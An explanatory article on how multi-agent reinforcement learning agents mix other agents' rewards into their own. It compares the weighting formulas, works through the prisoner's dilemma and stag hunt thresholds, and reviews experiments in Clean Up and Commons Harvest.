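# Mixing other agents' rewards into one's own in multi-agent reinforcement learning

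## Rewards, learning agents and the two ways of caring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others earn. If every agent learns only from its own reward, the whole group can end up badly off. One common remedy is to add some of the other agents' reward to each agent's own. Each agent then cares about the others in the limited sense that its training signal rises when they do well.

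The designer still has to decide which reward to add. It could be the reward the environment gives the other agent, or the reward the other agent trains on, which may already include other agents' rewards. Under the second option, when two agents care about each other, each one's reward depends on the other's. This circular dependence causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

### A single learning agent

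At every time step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each thing it might observe, the probability of each action. The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps counts as about 0.37 now. Discounting matters for cooperation because the reward for a helpful action often arrives late.

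The value of a situation is the expected return from there on if the agent keeps to its current policy. Many algorithms train a second component, the critic, to estimate these values. Suppose the critic estimates the current situation's value at 10. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a situation that the critic also values at 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action went better than expected by 1 + 0.99·10 − 10 = 0.9, so the algorithm makes that action a little more likely. A negative difference would make it less likely. The critic learns from the same rewards as the policy, so a designer who changes the reward also changes the critic's estimates.

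### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes, and a separate reward function for each agent. The next state depends on the current state and the agents' simultaneous actions, and so may each agent's reward. Often an agent sees only part of the state, such as the area of the map around it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by how the agents' rewards relate: all agents may share one reward, one agent's gain may be another's loss, or the motives may be mixed. Adding others' rewards to one's own is mainly of interest in the mixed case.

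The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are also learning, the environment each agent faces keeps changing, and a policy that worked earlier may later fail.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that if independent learners converge to fixed, non-random strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Such an equilibrium is not necessarily a good one.

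The prisoner's dilemma is the textbook example. Two agents simultaneously choose, once, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets a reward of 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for agent 2. So two agents that each learn to maximize their own reward both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

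A situation like this, in which each agent's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off, is a social dilemma. Du and colleagues give exact conditions for two-player games. Mutual cooperation must give a player a higher reward than mutual defection (3 against 1) and than being the lone cooperator (3 against 0). Two rounds of mutual cooperation must also give a higher total than one round as the lone defector and one as the lone cooperator (6 against 5). Finally, there must be a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both. Greed means that defecting on a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with it (5 against 3), and fear means that defecting on a defector gives a higher reward than cooperating with it (1 against 0).

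In the stag hunt, fear is the only motive for not cooperating. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. If both hunt, they catch the stag, which is the best outcome for both, but a hunter who turns up alone gets hurt. Mushrooms are a modest but certain meal. Both hunting is an equilibrium and so is both gathering, and learners can settle into the second because a little doubt about the partner is enough to make hunting look worse than gathering. Suppose each hunter's reward is 2 for hunting together, 1 for gathering and −2 for hunting alone. Hunting is then worthwhile only for an agent at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt too. A less confident agent gathers, which makes its partner less confident in turn, and soon both gather.

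In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already stable for selfish agents, so concern for others only has to help them find it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the agents' rewards have to change before mutual cooperation is stable.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Matrix games like these leave out much of what makes cooperation hard. To cooperate in a fishery, for example, an agent has to learn a whole course of behaviour rather than choose a single action, and the benefits may come long after the sacrifices. Researchers therefore also use small grid-based video games, two of which recur throughout this research.

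*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game Clean Up. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up steadily in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. Past a certain level, none grow. Agents can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no reward. In the original version, each episode starts with the river just past the critical level, so no apples grow until an agent does some cleaning. This is a public goods problem because each agent would rather collect apples while others clean, but if no agent cleans, there are no apples to collect. Researchers still use the game to test altruism, for instance in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026).

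In Commons Harvest, or simply Harvest, agents have no work to do, and the difficulty is holding back from eating. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, and apples regrow only near other apples. In the version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test games, an eaten apple has a 2.5 per cent chance per step of growing back if at least three apples remain close by. The chance is 0.5 per cent with two apples nearby, 0.1 per cent with one, and zero with none, so the average wait rises from 40 steps to 1,000 as a patch thins out, and a patch stripped bare never regrows. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but when others are present it has a good reason to, since another agent may take that apple first.

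In both games, agents can also fire a beam at one another, but its effect depends on the version. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, a hit removes the target for 50 steps. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's. Group sizes also differ, with five agents in the original experiments and seven in Melting Pot's Clean Up, so scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

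Hughes and colleagues found that their baseline agents, trained only on their own rewards, failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) began with one agent and added more, one at a time, up to seven. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and the system collapsed. This happens because an agent that picks an apple gets all of it but shares the loss from slower regrowth with the whole group, so its share of the loss shrinks as the group grows.

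Their Clean Up agents did not collapse. In one recorded run, three of the seven cleaned at the start, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and returned to the river only when pollution had stopped the apples growing. But the researchers had given these agents a head start by first training a single agent in an easier version of the game, where any cleaning produced some apples, and starting the others from its policy. Some of what looks like selfishness in Clean Up is probably ignorance. An agent that has never seen a clean river lead to apples cannot learn that cleaning leads to reward, so it would not clean even for its own benefit.

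Willis and colleagues call a Markov game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. First, the group's total reward is higher when any one agent cooperates than when it defects. Second, each agent gains by defecting under at least one combination of the others' behaviour. Third, every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. They tested games for these conditions by training cooperative and defecting policies and mixing them in different proportions. In Commons Harvest, a defector earned more than it would have as a cooperator, however many others cooperated, but the group's total reward rose with every cooperator added.

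A third game, Externality Mushrooms, appears from its rules to set private gain against the common good, but it failed the check because the total reward was highest with one defector in the group. Sharing rewards did not help in that game, so a null result in a game that nobody has checked may reflect the game more than the method.

### Counting what others are paid, or what they train on

The raw reward r_i is what the environment gives agent i, such as 1 for an apple. The shaped reward u_i is what agent i trains on, after the designer has added any concern for others. A purely selfish agent has u_i = r_i. Other papers use different and sometimes conflicting names. Hughes and colleagues call the two extrinsic and subjective reward, and Du and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for the part that the designer adds. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards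 in Multi-Agent Systems*, use "intrinsic reward" to mean nearly the opposite, the agent's own reward before any altruism is added. Researchers normally judge success by raw rewards, often by their sum over the group. If they used shaped rewards, a designer could improve the score just by increasing the weights on other agents' rewards.

Economists and psychologists included other people's outcomes in a person's objective well before machine learning researchers did. Villin and Dimitrakakis trace their version to the psychologist Sawyer, who described altruism as the weight a person places on others' welfare relative to their own, with negative weights for people who want others to do badly. Social value orientation, a related measure from psychology, expresses this trade-off as an angle. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the added term a social preference, and Mohamed, Kotamreddy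 and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, credit behavioural economics and social psychology with the idea.

In raw mixing, an agent adds a weighted share of the others' raw rewards. Suppose that during some stretch of Clean Up agent 1 spends most of its time at the river and eats 2 apples, while agent 2 eats 6. If agent 1 gives agent 2's reward a weight of 0.5, then

u_1 = r_1 + 0.5·r_2 = 2 + 0.5·6 = 5.

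The additive form, r_1 + a·r_2, keeps the agent's own reward at full weight and adds the other agent's reward with weight a. At a = 1, each agent trains on the sum of the two rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent would then get 6 if both cooperate, 5 if exactly one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other agent does, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

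As α rises, the convex form, (1−α)·r_1 + α·r_2, gives less weight to the agent's own reward and more to the other's. With α = 0.5, rewards of 2 and 6 give 0.5·2 + 0.5·6 = 4. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own reward. The additive form cannot express this last case with any finite weight. Peysakhovich and Lerer use the convex form for their prosocial agents. In larger groups, the other agents' average reward often replaces r_2.

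In nested mixing, an agent adds a weighted share of the others' shaped rewards instead of their raw rewards. The argument for this is that an agent that cares about others is not trying to maximise its raw reward, so its raw reward is an incomplete measure of how well things are going by its own standards. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) raises this objection to the ordinary convex form, in which agent 1 counts agent 2's raw reward, r_2, even though an altruistic agent 2 acts on its shaped reward, u_2.

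If agent 2 is selfish, the two designs coincide, because u_2 is then just r_2. They come apart when the care is mutual. Let both agents in the Clean Up example use the additive form with a weight of 0.5:

u_1 = 2 + 0.5·u_2, where u_2 = 6 + 0.5·u_1.

Raw mixing needed only the two rewards from the environment. Now each agent's shaped reward depends on the other's, so neither can be computed first. Whether the two equations have a sensible solution depends on the weights. The convex form has the same circularity, with u_2 in place of r_2 and u_1 in place of r_1.

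## Formulas for weighting others' raw rewards

Mixing raw rewards has no such circularity, so the designer only has to decide how much the others' rewards count relative to the agent's own. Researchers use about six formulas for this, and a weight of 0.5 means something different in almost every one.

### Converting between the forms

Multiplying an agent's whole shaped reward by a positive number does not change which action is best for it, so with two agents only the ratio between the two weights matters. The ratio of the other agent's weight to the agent's own is a in the additive form, r_1 + a·r_2, and α/(1−α) in the convex form, (1−α)·r_1 + α·r_2. Setting the two equal gives α = a/(1+a), so an additive weight of 0.5 is equivalent to a convex weight of one third, and an additive weight of 1 is equivalent to a convex weight of 0.5.

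Some papers mix the agent's own reward with the group's average instead, as in (1−β)·r_1 + β·(r_1 + r_2)/2. The agent's own reward counts for half of that average, so β must be twice α to give the other agent's reward the same weight. Others keep the agent's full reward and add a fraction λ of the group's total. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) presents four such formulas from earlier work on altruism in games and proves how to convert between them.

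Social value orientation (SVO) turns the ratio into an angle θ. In the version from McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, agent i trains on

u_i = cos θ · r_i + sin θ · (the average of the others' raw rewards).

For two agents, the ratio of the weights is tan θ, so tan θ = a. An agent at 0 degrees is selfish, one at 45 degrees weighs both rewards equally, and one at 90 degrees ignores its own reward. At a negative angle, the other agent's gains lower the agent's mixed reward. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used an angle of −15 degrees to train competitive agents in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

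The table gives the conversions for two agents. Its last two columns hold the thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma that the next part derives.

| Form | Setting that matches a | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive weight a | a | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Convex weight α | a/(1+a) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share β of the group average | 2a/(1+a) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| SVO angle θ | arctan a | 14° | 34° |
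| Share s of own reward kept | 1/(1+a) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share λ of the group total added | a/(1−a) | 0.33 | 2 |

The positive multiplier doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can affect training. Many algorithms give the agent a fixed-size bonus for varied behaviour to keep it exploring. At a = 1, the additive form produces rewards twice as large as the matching convex form, so the bonus has half the influence. Two experiments with equivalent weights can produce different results for this reason alone.

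Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping α at or below 0.5. At those values, an agent gives up some of its own reward only if its partner gains at least as much, so its sacrifices never lower the total. An agent with α = 0.75 would give up 2 units of reward for its partner to gain 1.

With more than two agents, the designer must also choose between the others' sum and their average. Suppose a is 0.5. If the agent adds half of the others' sum, its own reward has two thirds of the total weight with one other agent, but a quarter with six. If it adds half of their average, its own reward has two thirds of the weight in both cases, and with six others, each of their rewards has a twelfth of the weight of its own.

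SVO averages the other agents' rewards, so an angle of 45 degrees weights everyone equally only when there are two agents. In a five-agent game, an agent at 45 degrees gives each other agent a quarter of the weight it gives itself. Weighting all five equally requires tan θ = 4, or an angle of about 76 degrees.

### The prisoner's dilemma with raw mixing

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the additive form gives agent 1 these rewards to train on (its raw rewards are the values at a = 0):

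| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| Agent 1 defects | 5 | 1 + a |

If agent 2 defects, cooperating is at least as good for agent 1 as defecting when 5a ≥ 1 + a, or a ≥ 1/4. If agent 2 cooperates, the condition is 3 + 3a ≥ 5, or a ≥ 2/3. Each threshold is the reward agent 1 loses by cooperating divided by the reward agent 2 gains from it. When agent 2 defects, agent 1 loses 1 by cooperating and raises agent 2's reward from 1 to 5. When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 loses 2 and raises agent 2's reward from 0 to 3, so the threshold is higher.

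Defection is the best reply to whatever the partner does when a is below 1/4, and cooperation is the best reply when a is at least 2/3. Between these thresholds, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's action. The upper threshold corresponds to α = 0.4 in the convex form and to an SVO angle of about 34 degrees.

In that middle range, mutual cooperation is not stable. If two agents both have a = 0.5, each could raise its shaped reward from 4.5 to 5 by defecting on the other. When neither agent randomises, the only stable outcomes are those in which one cooperates and gets a raw reward of 0 while the other defects and gets 5. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability two thirds, for an average raw reward of about 2.6 each. The average raw reward in all these outcomes is higher than the 1 each that selfish agents get, but each agent would rather be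 the one that defects while the other cooperates.

Some prisoner's dilemmas have no such range. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Cooperating then always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so both thresholds are a = 1/3.

These thresholds apply to each agent separately. An agent with a = 0.7 that meets a selfish partner will keep cooperating while the partner keeps defecting, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the partner gives any weight to the agent's reward.

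### Two formulas for social value orientation

The formula with cosines and sines is a projection: it measures how far the pair of rewards, own and others', extends in the direction of the agent's angle. An earlier formula under the same name works quite differently. In McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, the angle is a target for how rewards should be distributed, and the agent pays a penalty for missing it:

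u_i = r_i − w·|θ_target − θ_observed|, where θ_observed = arctan(others' average reward / r_i).

In the Clean Up example, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 6, so the observed angle is arctan 3, about 72 degrees. If agent 1's target is 45 degrees, it misses by 27 degrees. If agent 2 then eats one more apple, the observed angle moves further from the target and agent 1's shaped reward falls, whereas under the projection formula at 45 degrees it would rise. The penalty with a 45-degree target therefore rewards an agent for equality and doesn't make it altruistic towards anyone who is already ahead.

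The two also differ at 90 degrees. A projection agent at that angle ignores its own reward, while a penalty agent with that target still counts its own reward in full and has only the penalty to counteract it.

The size of the rewards also has a different effect here. Rewards of 2 and 6 give the same observed angle as 200 and 600, so the penalty stays the same while the agent's own reward grows a hundredfold. The weight w therefore has to suit the game's rewards. McKee and colleagues tuned it separately for two games, choosing 0.2 for a version of Harvest and 0.1 for Clean Up.

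Zero rewards cause no problem in the projection, where they add nothing. The penalty formula, however, divides by the agent's own reward. If that is zero and the others' average is positive, the sensible value for the angle is 90 degrees, but if everyone's reward is zero, the angle is undefined. Nobody eats anything on most steps of an apple-picking game, so a program needs a rule for this case. A rule that returns 0 degrees, as common software functions do, would penalize a prosocial agent on every such step. McKee and colleagues smoothed rewards over time before computing the angle, which makes these steps rarer.

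Negative rewards are a bigger problem for the penalty formula. At 45 degrees, the projection gives −1.41 when each agent receives −1. In the penalty formula as written, the ratio of −1 to −1 is 1, so the observed angle is 45 degrees, the same as if both agents had gained. Two agents that had just reduced each other's rewards equally would therefore be on target. An arctangent that accounts for the signs of both rewards would distinguish shared losses from shared gains. Shared losses are plausible because both games include a beam that subtracts 50 from its target's reward, and the selfish agents fired it often early in training.

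A designer might add a constant to every reward to avoid negative numbers. Apt and Schäfer proved that this does not change the amount of altruism a matrix game needs. It does not affect the projection formula either, but it does affect the penalty formula. For example, adding 2 to rewards of 0 and 2 changes the observed angle from 90 to 63 degrees.

In a Markov game, the constant must also be added at every step, whatever the agents do. McKee, Bai and Fiske trained their agents in Coins, a two-player game in which picking up any coin earns 1, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also reduces that player's reward by 2. For two of their three studies with human players, they added 2 to both players' rewards for each coin collected and argued that this preserved the dilemma. But they added nothing when no coin was collected. Taking the other player's coin therefore changes the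 pair's total reward by −1 in the original game and by +3 in the altered one. The pair still does better if the coin's owner collects it, for a total of 5, but taking it is now better than leaving it uncollected.

### Formulas that compare rewards

Inequity aversion is easy to confuse with raw mixing because it too makes an agent's training reward depend on what others get. The difference is that it depends on who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from behavioural economics. For two agents, with e for the weight on envy and g for the weight on guilt, it is

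u_1 = r_1 − e·max(r_2 − r_1, 0) − g·max(r_1 − r_2, 0).

With more than two agents, each term is an average over the others. With two, the formula reduces to (1−g)·r_1 + g·r_2 while agent 1 is ahead, which is the convex form with α = g. While agent 1 is behind, the formula becomes (1+e)·r_1 − e·r_2, so the other agent's reward counts against it. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with e = 5 and g = 0.05. With those values, an agent that has 2 apples when the other has 6 trains on a reward of 2 − 5·4 = −18.

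In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt of at least 0.4 stops an agent from defecting on a cooperator. The threshold is the same as for α because a lone defector is ahead. But no amount of guilt or envy makes an agent cooperate with a defector, since doing so would lower its own reward and put it behind. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation, and the game resembles a stag hunt. Strong enough raw mixing removes the mutual defection equilibrium.

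Wei and colleagues join altruism and fairness in one formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function from economics. They use α for the weight on the agent's own reward. With α on the other's reward instead, as in the convex form above, it reads

u_1 = ((1−α)·r_1^ρ + α·r_2^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ sets the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary convex form. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the setting with no concern for inequality, but their equation is linear only at ρ = 1.) As ρ falls, the formula gives unequal rewards a lower value. With equal weights, rewards of 4 and 4 are worth 4 at every ρ, while rewards of 2 and 6 are worth 4 at ρ = 1, about 3.5 as ρ approaches 0, and 3 at ρ = −1. As ρ approaches −∞, the value of 2 and 6 approaches 2, the smaller reward.

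This formula fails for negative rewards, because a fractional power of a negative number is not generally a real number. Wei and colleagues therefore apply it to gains and losses separately and subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. For any ρ below 1, the agent then prefers uneven losses to even ones with the same total, because unevenness shrinks the amount subtracted. At ρ = −1, for example, losses of 2 and 6 count as −3, but losses of 4 and 4 count as −4. When ρ is 0 or less, a gain or loss that falls entirely on one agent counts as zero.

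All the formulas that compare rewards can mislead if they are applied to single steps. If two agents eat apples on alternate steps, each is ahead one moment and behind the next, although they are doing equally well. To avoid this, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, and Wei and colleagues apply their formula to whole discounted returns. Raw mixing doesn't need either adjustment because it is linear, so mixing the rewards at every step and then summing gives the same result as summing each agent's rewards and then mixing.

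### Why the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply

Reward shaping means adding something to the environment's reward. One kind, potential-based shaping, comes with a guarantee. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a clean river has potential 10 and a dirty one 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent earns a bonus of 9.9 when the river becomes clean and loses 10 when it becomes dirty again. Over a whole run, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so it cancels, leaving only −Φ of the starting state (in episodes that end, the final state must have potential zero). No action affects that remainder, so the bonus doesn't change which policies are best. Similarly, with several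 agents, shifting each agent's return by a constant changes no best reply, so the game keeps its equilibria.

As Wei and colleagues note, researchers have proved such a result only for a small class of shaped rewards. Raw mixing is outside that class because the added term a·r_2 depends on what the other agent earns and in general does not cancel over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, setting a = 1 moves the only equilibrium from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and mixing helps there only because it changes the equilibrium. Potential-based shaping can help agents find a good equilibrium that already exists, as in a stag hunt, provided that the designer knows which states are good. Mixing requires no such knowledge, but it changes the game, and strategies that do well in the changed game are not guaranteed to do well in the original.

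### How much care a game needs

To model concern for others, Apt and Schäfer add λ times the group's total reward to each player's own reward. Their selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest possible total reward is also a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

To compute it, they start from such an outcome and consider every deviation that would profit a single player. For each one, they divide the deviator's gain by the group's loss and call the result the appeal factor. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2, while the total falls from 6 to 5. The appeal factor is 2, so the selfishness level is also 2, which corresponds to a = 2/3.

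The measure distinguishes between games that look alike. In one many-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator pays a cost c and gives a benefit b to every other player. The level is c/(b(n−1) − c), which falls as the group grows because each sacrifice helps more players. In a public goods game, the organiser multiplies all contributions by a factor and divides the result evenly. If the factor is 2, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its contribution.

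For some games the level is infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, each player chooses how much of a shared resource to use, and a player's reward is its own use multiplied by the fraction left unused. The total reward is highest when the players together use half. From there, a tiny increase in one player's use brings that player a small gain and reduces the total by far less, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. An infinite λ corresponds to a = 1, so the exact optimum is stable only if players weight others' rewards as much as their own. Lower values of a still bring the total close to its maximum. With two players at equilibrium, selfish players reach 89 per cent of the best total, players with a = 0.5 reach 98 per cent, and players with a = 0.9 reach 99.9 per cent.

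A more serious weakness is that the selfishness level requires only one good equilibrium. The stag hunt has a level of 0 because hunting together is already stable, yet learners often end up gathering. Willis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the self-interest level, which is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while cooperation remains the best response to whatever the others do. A high self-interest level means that agents need to share little of their reward. The prisoner's dilemma above has a self-interest level of 0.6.

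The stricter standard cannot always be met. In the stag hunt described earlier, a gatherer gets 1 whether or not its partner hunts, so hunting alone helps nobody and no weight on the partner's reward makes it worthwhile. However, care does lower how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt before it hunts too, from 75 per cent to 75/(1 + a) per cent, which is 37.5 per cent at a = 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved more generally that, in games of this type, more care by either agent widens the range of initial beliefs from which both end up hunting.

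Willis and colleagues also show that sharing equally with everyone can make players give away more of their reward than necessary. In one of their three-player games, a player that cooperates loses 1 and gives 3 to the next player in a circle. Players can keep at most 60 per cent of their own reward if they must share the rest equally with both others, but 75 per cent if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it.

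Clean Up and Commons Harvest are too complex for this calculation, so in later work Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They started with agents that had learned selfishly in a group of seven, lowered s in steps, and looked for the largest value at which the group performed close to its best. They estimated this value at 0.29–0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25–0.29 for Clean Up. In additive terms, an agent must give each of the six others' rewards between a third and two fifths of the weight it gives its own in Commons Harvest, and between two fifths and a half in Clean Up. Unlike the figures for matrix games, these estimates also depend on the learning algorithm and on where training starts. Slightly less sharing was enough when training started from agents that had only played alone.

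## What experiments with raw mixing have found

Cooperation becomes an agent's best choice at a threshold, such as a = 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that learn by trial and error may still fail to learn to cooperate. Even if they do, a few may do all the work while the rest collect the reward. Experiments with raw mixing have found both problems, but also some clear successes.

### One caring agent in a stag hunt

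Peysakhovich and Lerer considered a designer who controls only one of two agents and wants that agent to earn as much raw reward as possible. In a stag hunt, adding the partner's reward to the agent's own can serve this goal better than training on its own reward alone, because it changes what the partner learns.

In the stag hunt described earlier, with rewards of 2 for hunting together, 1 for gathering and −2 for hunting alone, a selfish agent hunts only if it is at least 75 per cent sure of its partner. At a = 1 the threshold is 37.5 per cent, because the agent also counts the 4 that its partner loses when left to hunt alone. (Rewards of 4, 3 and 0 give the same two thresholds.)

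Suppose both agents start out 65 per cent sure that the other will hunt, and after every round each moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what the other just did. Two selfish agents gather from the first round and become more confident that gathering is right. If agent 1 has a = 1 instead, it hunts while agent 2 gathers. After four rounds agent 2's estimate is 77 per cent and agent 1's is 43 per cent, which is still above agent 1's threshold for hunting. From the fifth round both hunt. Agent 1 gave up 3 in each of the first four rounds and now gains 1 per round, so it recovers its losses after twelve joint hunts.

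If both start at 50 per cent, however, agent 1 stops hunting after three rounds, before agent 2 is confident enough to start, and both end up gathering. Two caring agents would have hunted together from the start. Under this learning rule, the agents need a shared starting confidence of 75 per cent to hunt together if both are selfish, a little over 60 per cent if one is caring, and 37.5 per cent if both are caring.

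Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on this game with a policy gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt together.

With five agents, the effect of making one prosocial depended on which agents played together. When four agents each played only with a central fifth, making that agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. A single prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with one another.

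Prosociality helped even less in the weak-link game, where each of five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5, loses that much reward, and receives A times the lowest effort in the group. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high. This may be because an extra unit of effort is worthwhile only if all four others match it. If A is 2, a selfish agent must be at least 50 per cent sure that they will, which means about 84 per cent sure of each one if they choose independently. An agent that trains half on its own reward and half on the group's average must still be about 74 per cent sure of each.

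Peysakhovich and Lerer also built small grid games with the same structure. In one, two agents can pick up plants worth 1 or meet on a stag worth 5 to each, but an agent that steps on the stag alone loses points. In another, a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 to each agent. They call this second game Harvest, but its rules differ from those of Commons Harvest.

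A single prosocial agent helped in this version of Harvest but made little difference in the grid stag hunt. In Harvest, agents easily find mature plants by chance, so once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other soon learns to wait too. In the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone early in training, so even a prosocial agent learns to run away. Making both agents prosocial helped more in the stag hunt, because each then had a reason to keep the other from being caught alone.

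This assumes that the partner is still learning. If the partner's behavior is fixed, the prosocial agent gains nothing by hunting alone. The evidence that a single prosocial agent benefits comes mainly from this one paper, because most later experiments gave social preferences to every agent in the group.

### Populations with different orientations

McKee and colleagues tested whether groups of agents benefit when their members differ in how much they care about others, as people do. They trained populations of 30 agents on Clean Up and on a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, drawing five agents for each episode. In uniform populations, every agent had the same social value orientation, either 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In mixed populations, the angles varied around a mean between 15 and 75 degrees. For each game, they trained 12 uniform and 80 mixed populations.

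These agents used the penalty formula, which resembles raw mixing but uses the angle as a target for how rewards should be divided. The table gives total rewards and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
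| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in Harvest but divided it very unevenly. An agent with a target of 90 degrees meets it exactly if it has nothing and the others have something. Most of the population could therefore reach the target if a few agents ate nearly all the apples, which is roughly what happened.

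In Clean Up, the mixed population with a mean of 75 degrees earned more than three times as much reward as the uniform altruists and shared it far more evenly. McKee and colleagues credit the population's diversity. But they trained no uniform population at 75 degrees, so the difference could come from the angle alone. They trained both mixed and uniform populations only at a mean of 45 degrees, where mixing the angles made a modest difference in Harvest and both kinds earned almost nothing in Clean Up.

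A better test of diversity compares mixed populations that have wide and narrow spreads of angles. In Harvest, a wider spread slightly raised the median agent's reward when the mean angle was high (p = 0.03). In Clean Up, it had no reliable effect (p = 0.30). There is much stronger evidence that a high mean angle helps than that a wide spread does.

The angle did affect what each agent learned. In one successful mixed population per game, agents with higher angles were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch, and in Clean Up they removed more pollution and left for the river while apples were still left to pick.

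Madhushani and colleagues used this kind of variety to try to train an agent that copes well with unfamiliar partners. They first used the projection formula to train a set of partners with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees. Then they trained an ordinary selfish agent against these partners and tested it with partners it had not met. For comparison, they trained another agent against purely selfish partners. The games were grid versions of the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a game in which each player would like to take a risk but the worst outcome follows if both do.

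On a scale where 0 is the worst agent tested and 1 the best, training with varied partners raised the average score in the stag hunt from 0.856 to 0.876, but lowered it in chicken from 0.745 to 0.696 and in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.777 to 0.738. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so the gain of 0.02 in the stag hunt could easily be chance. The difference in behaviour there is more convincing, because the agent trained with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, while the other agent always defected.

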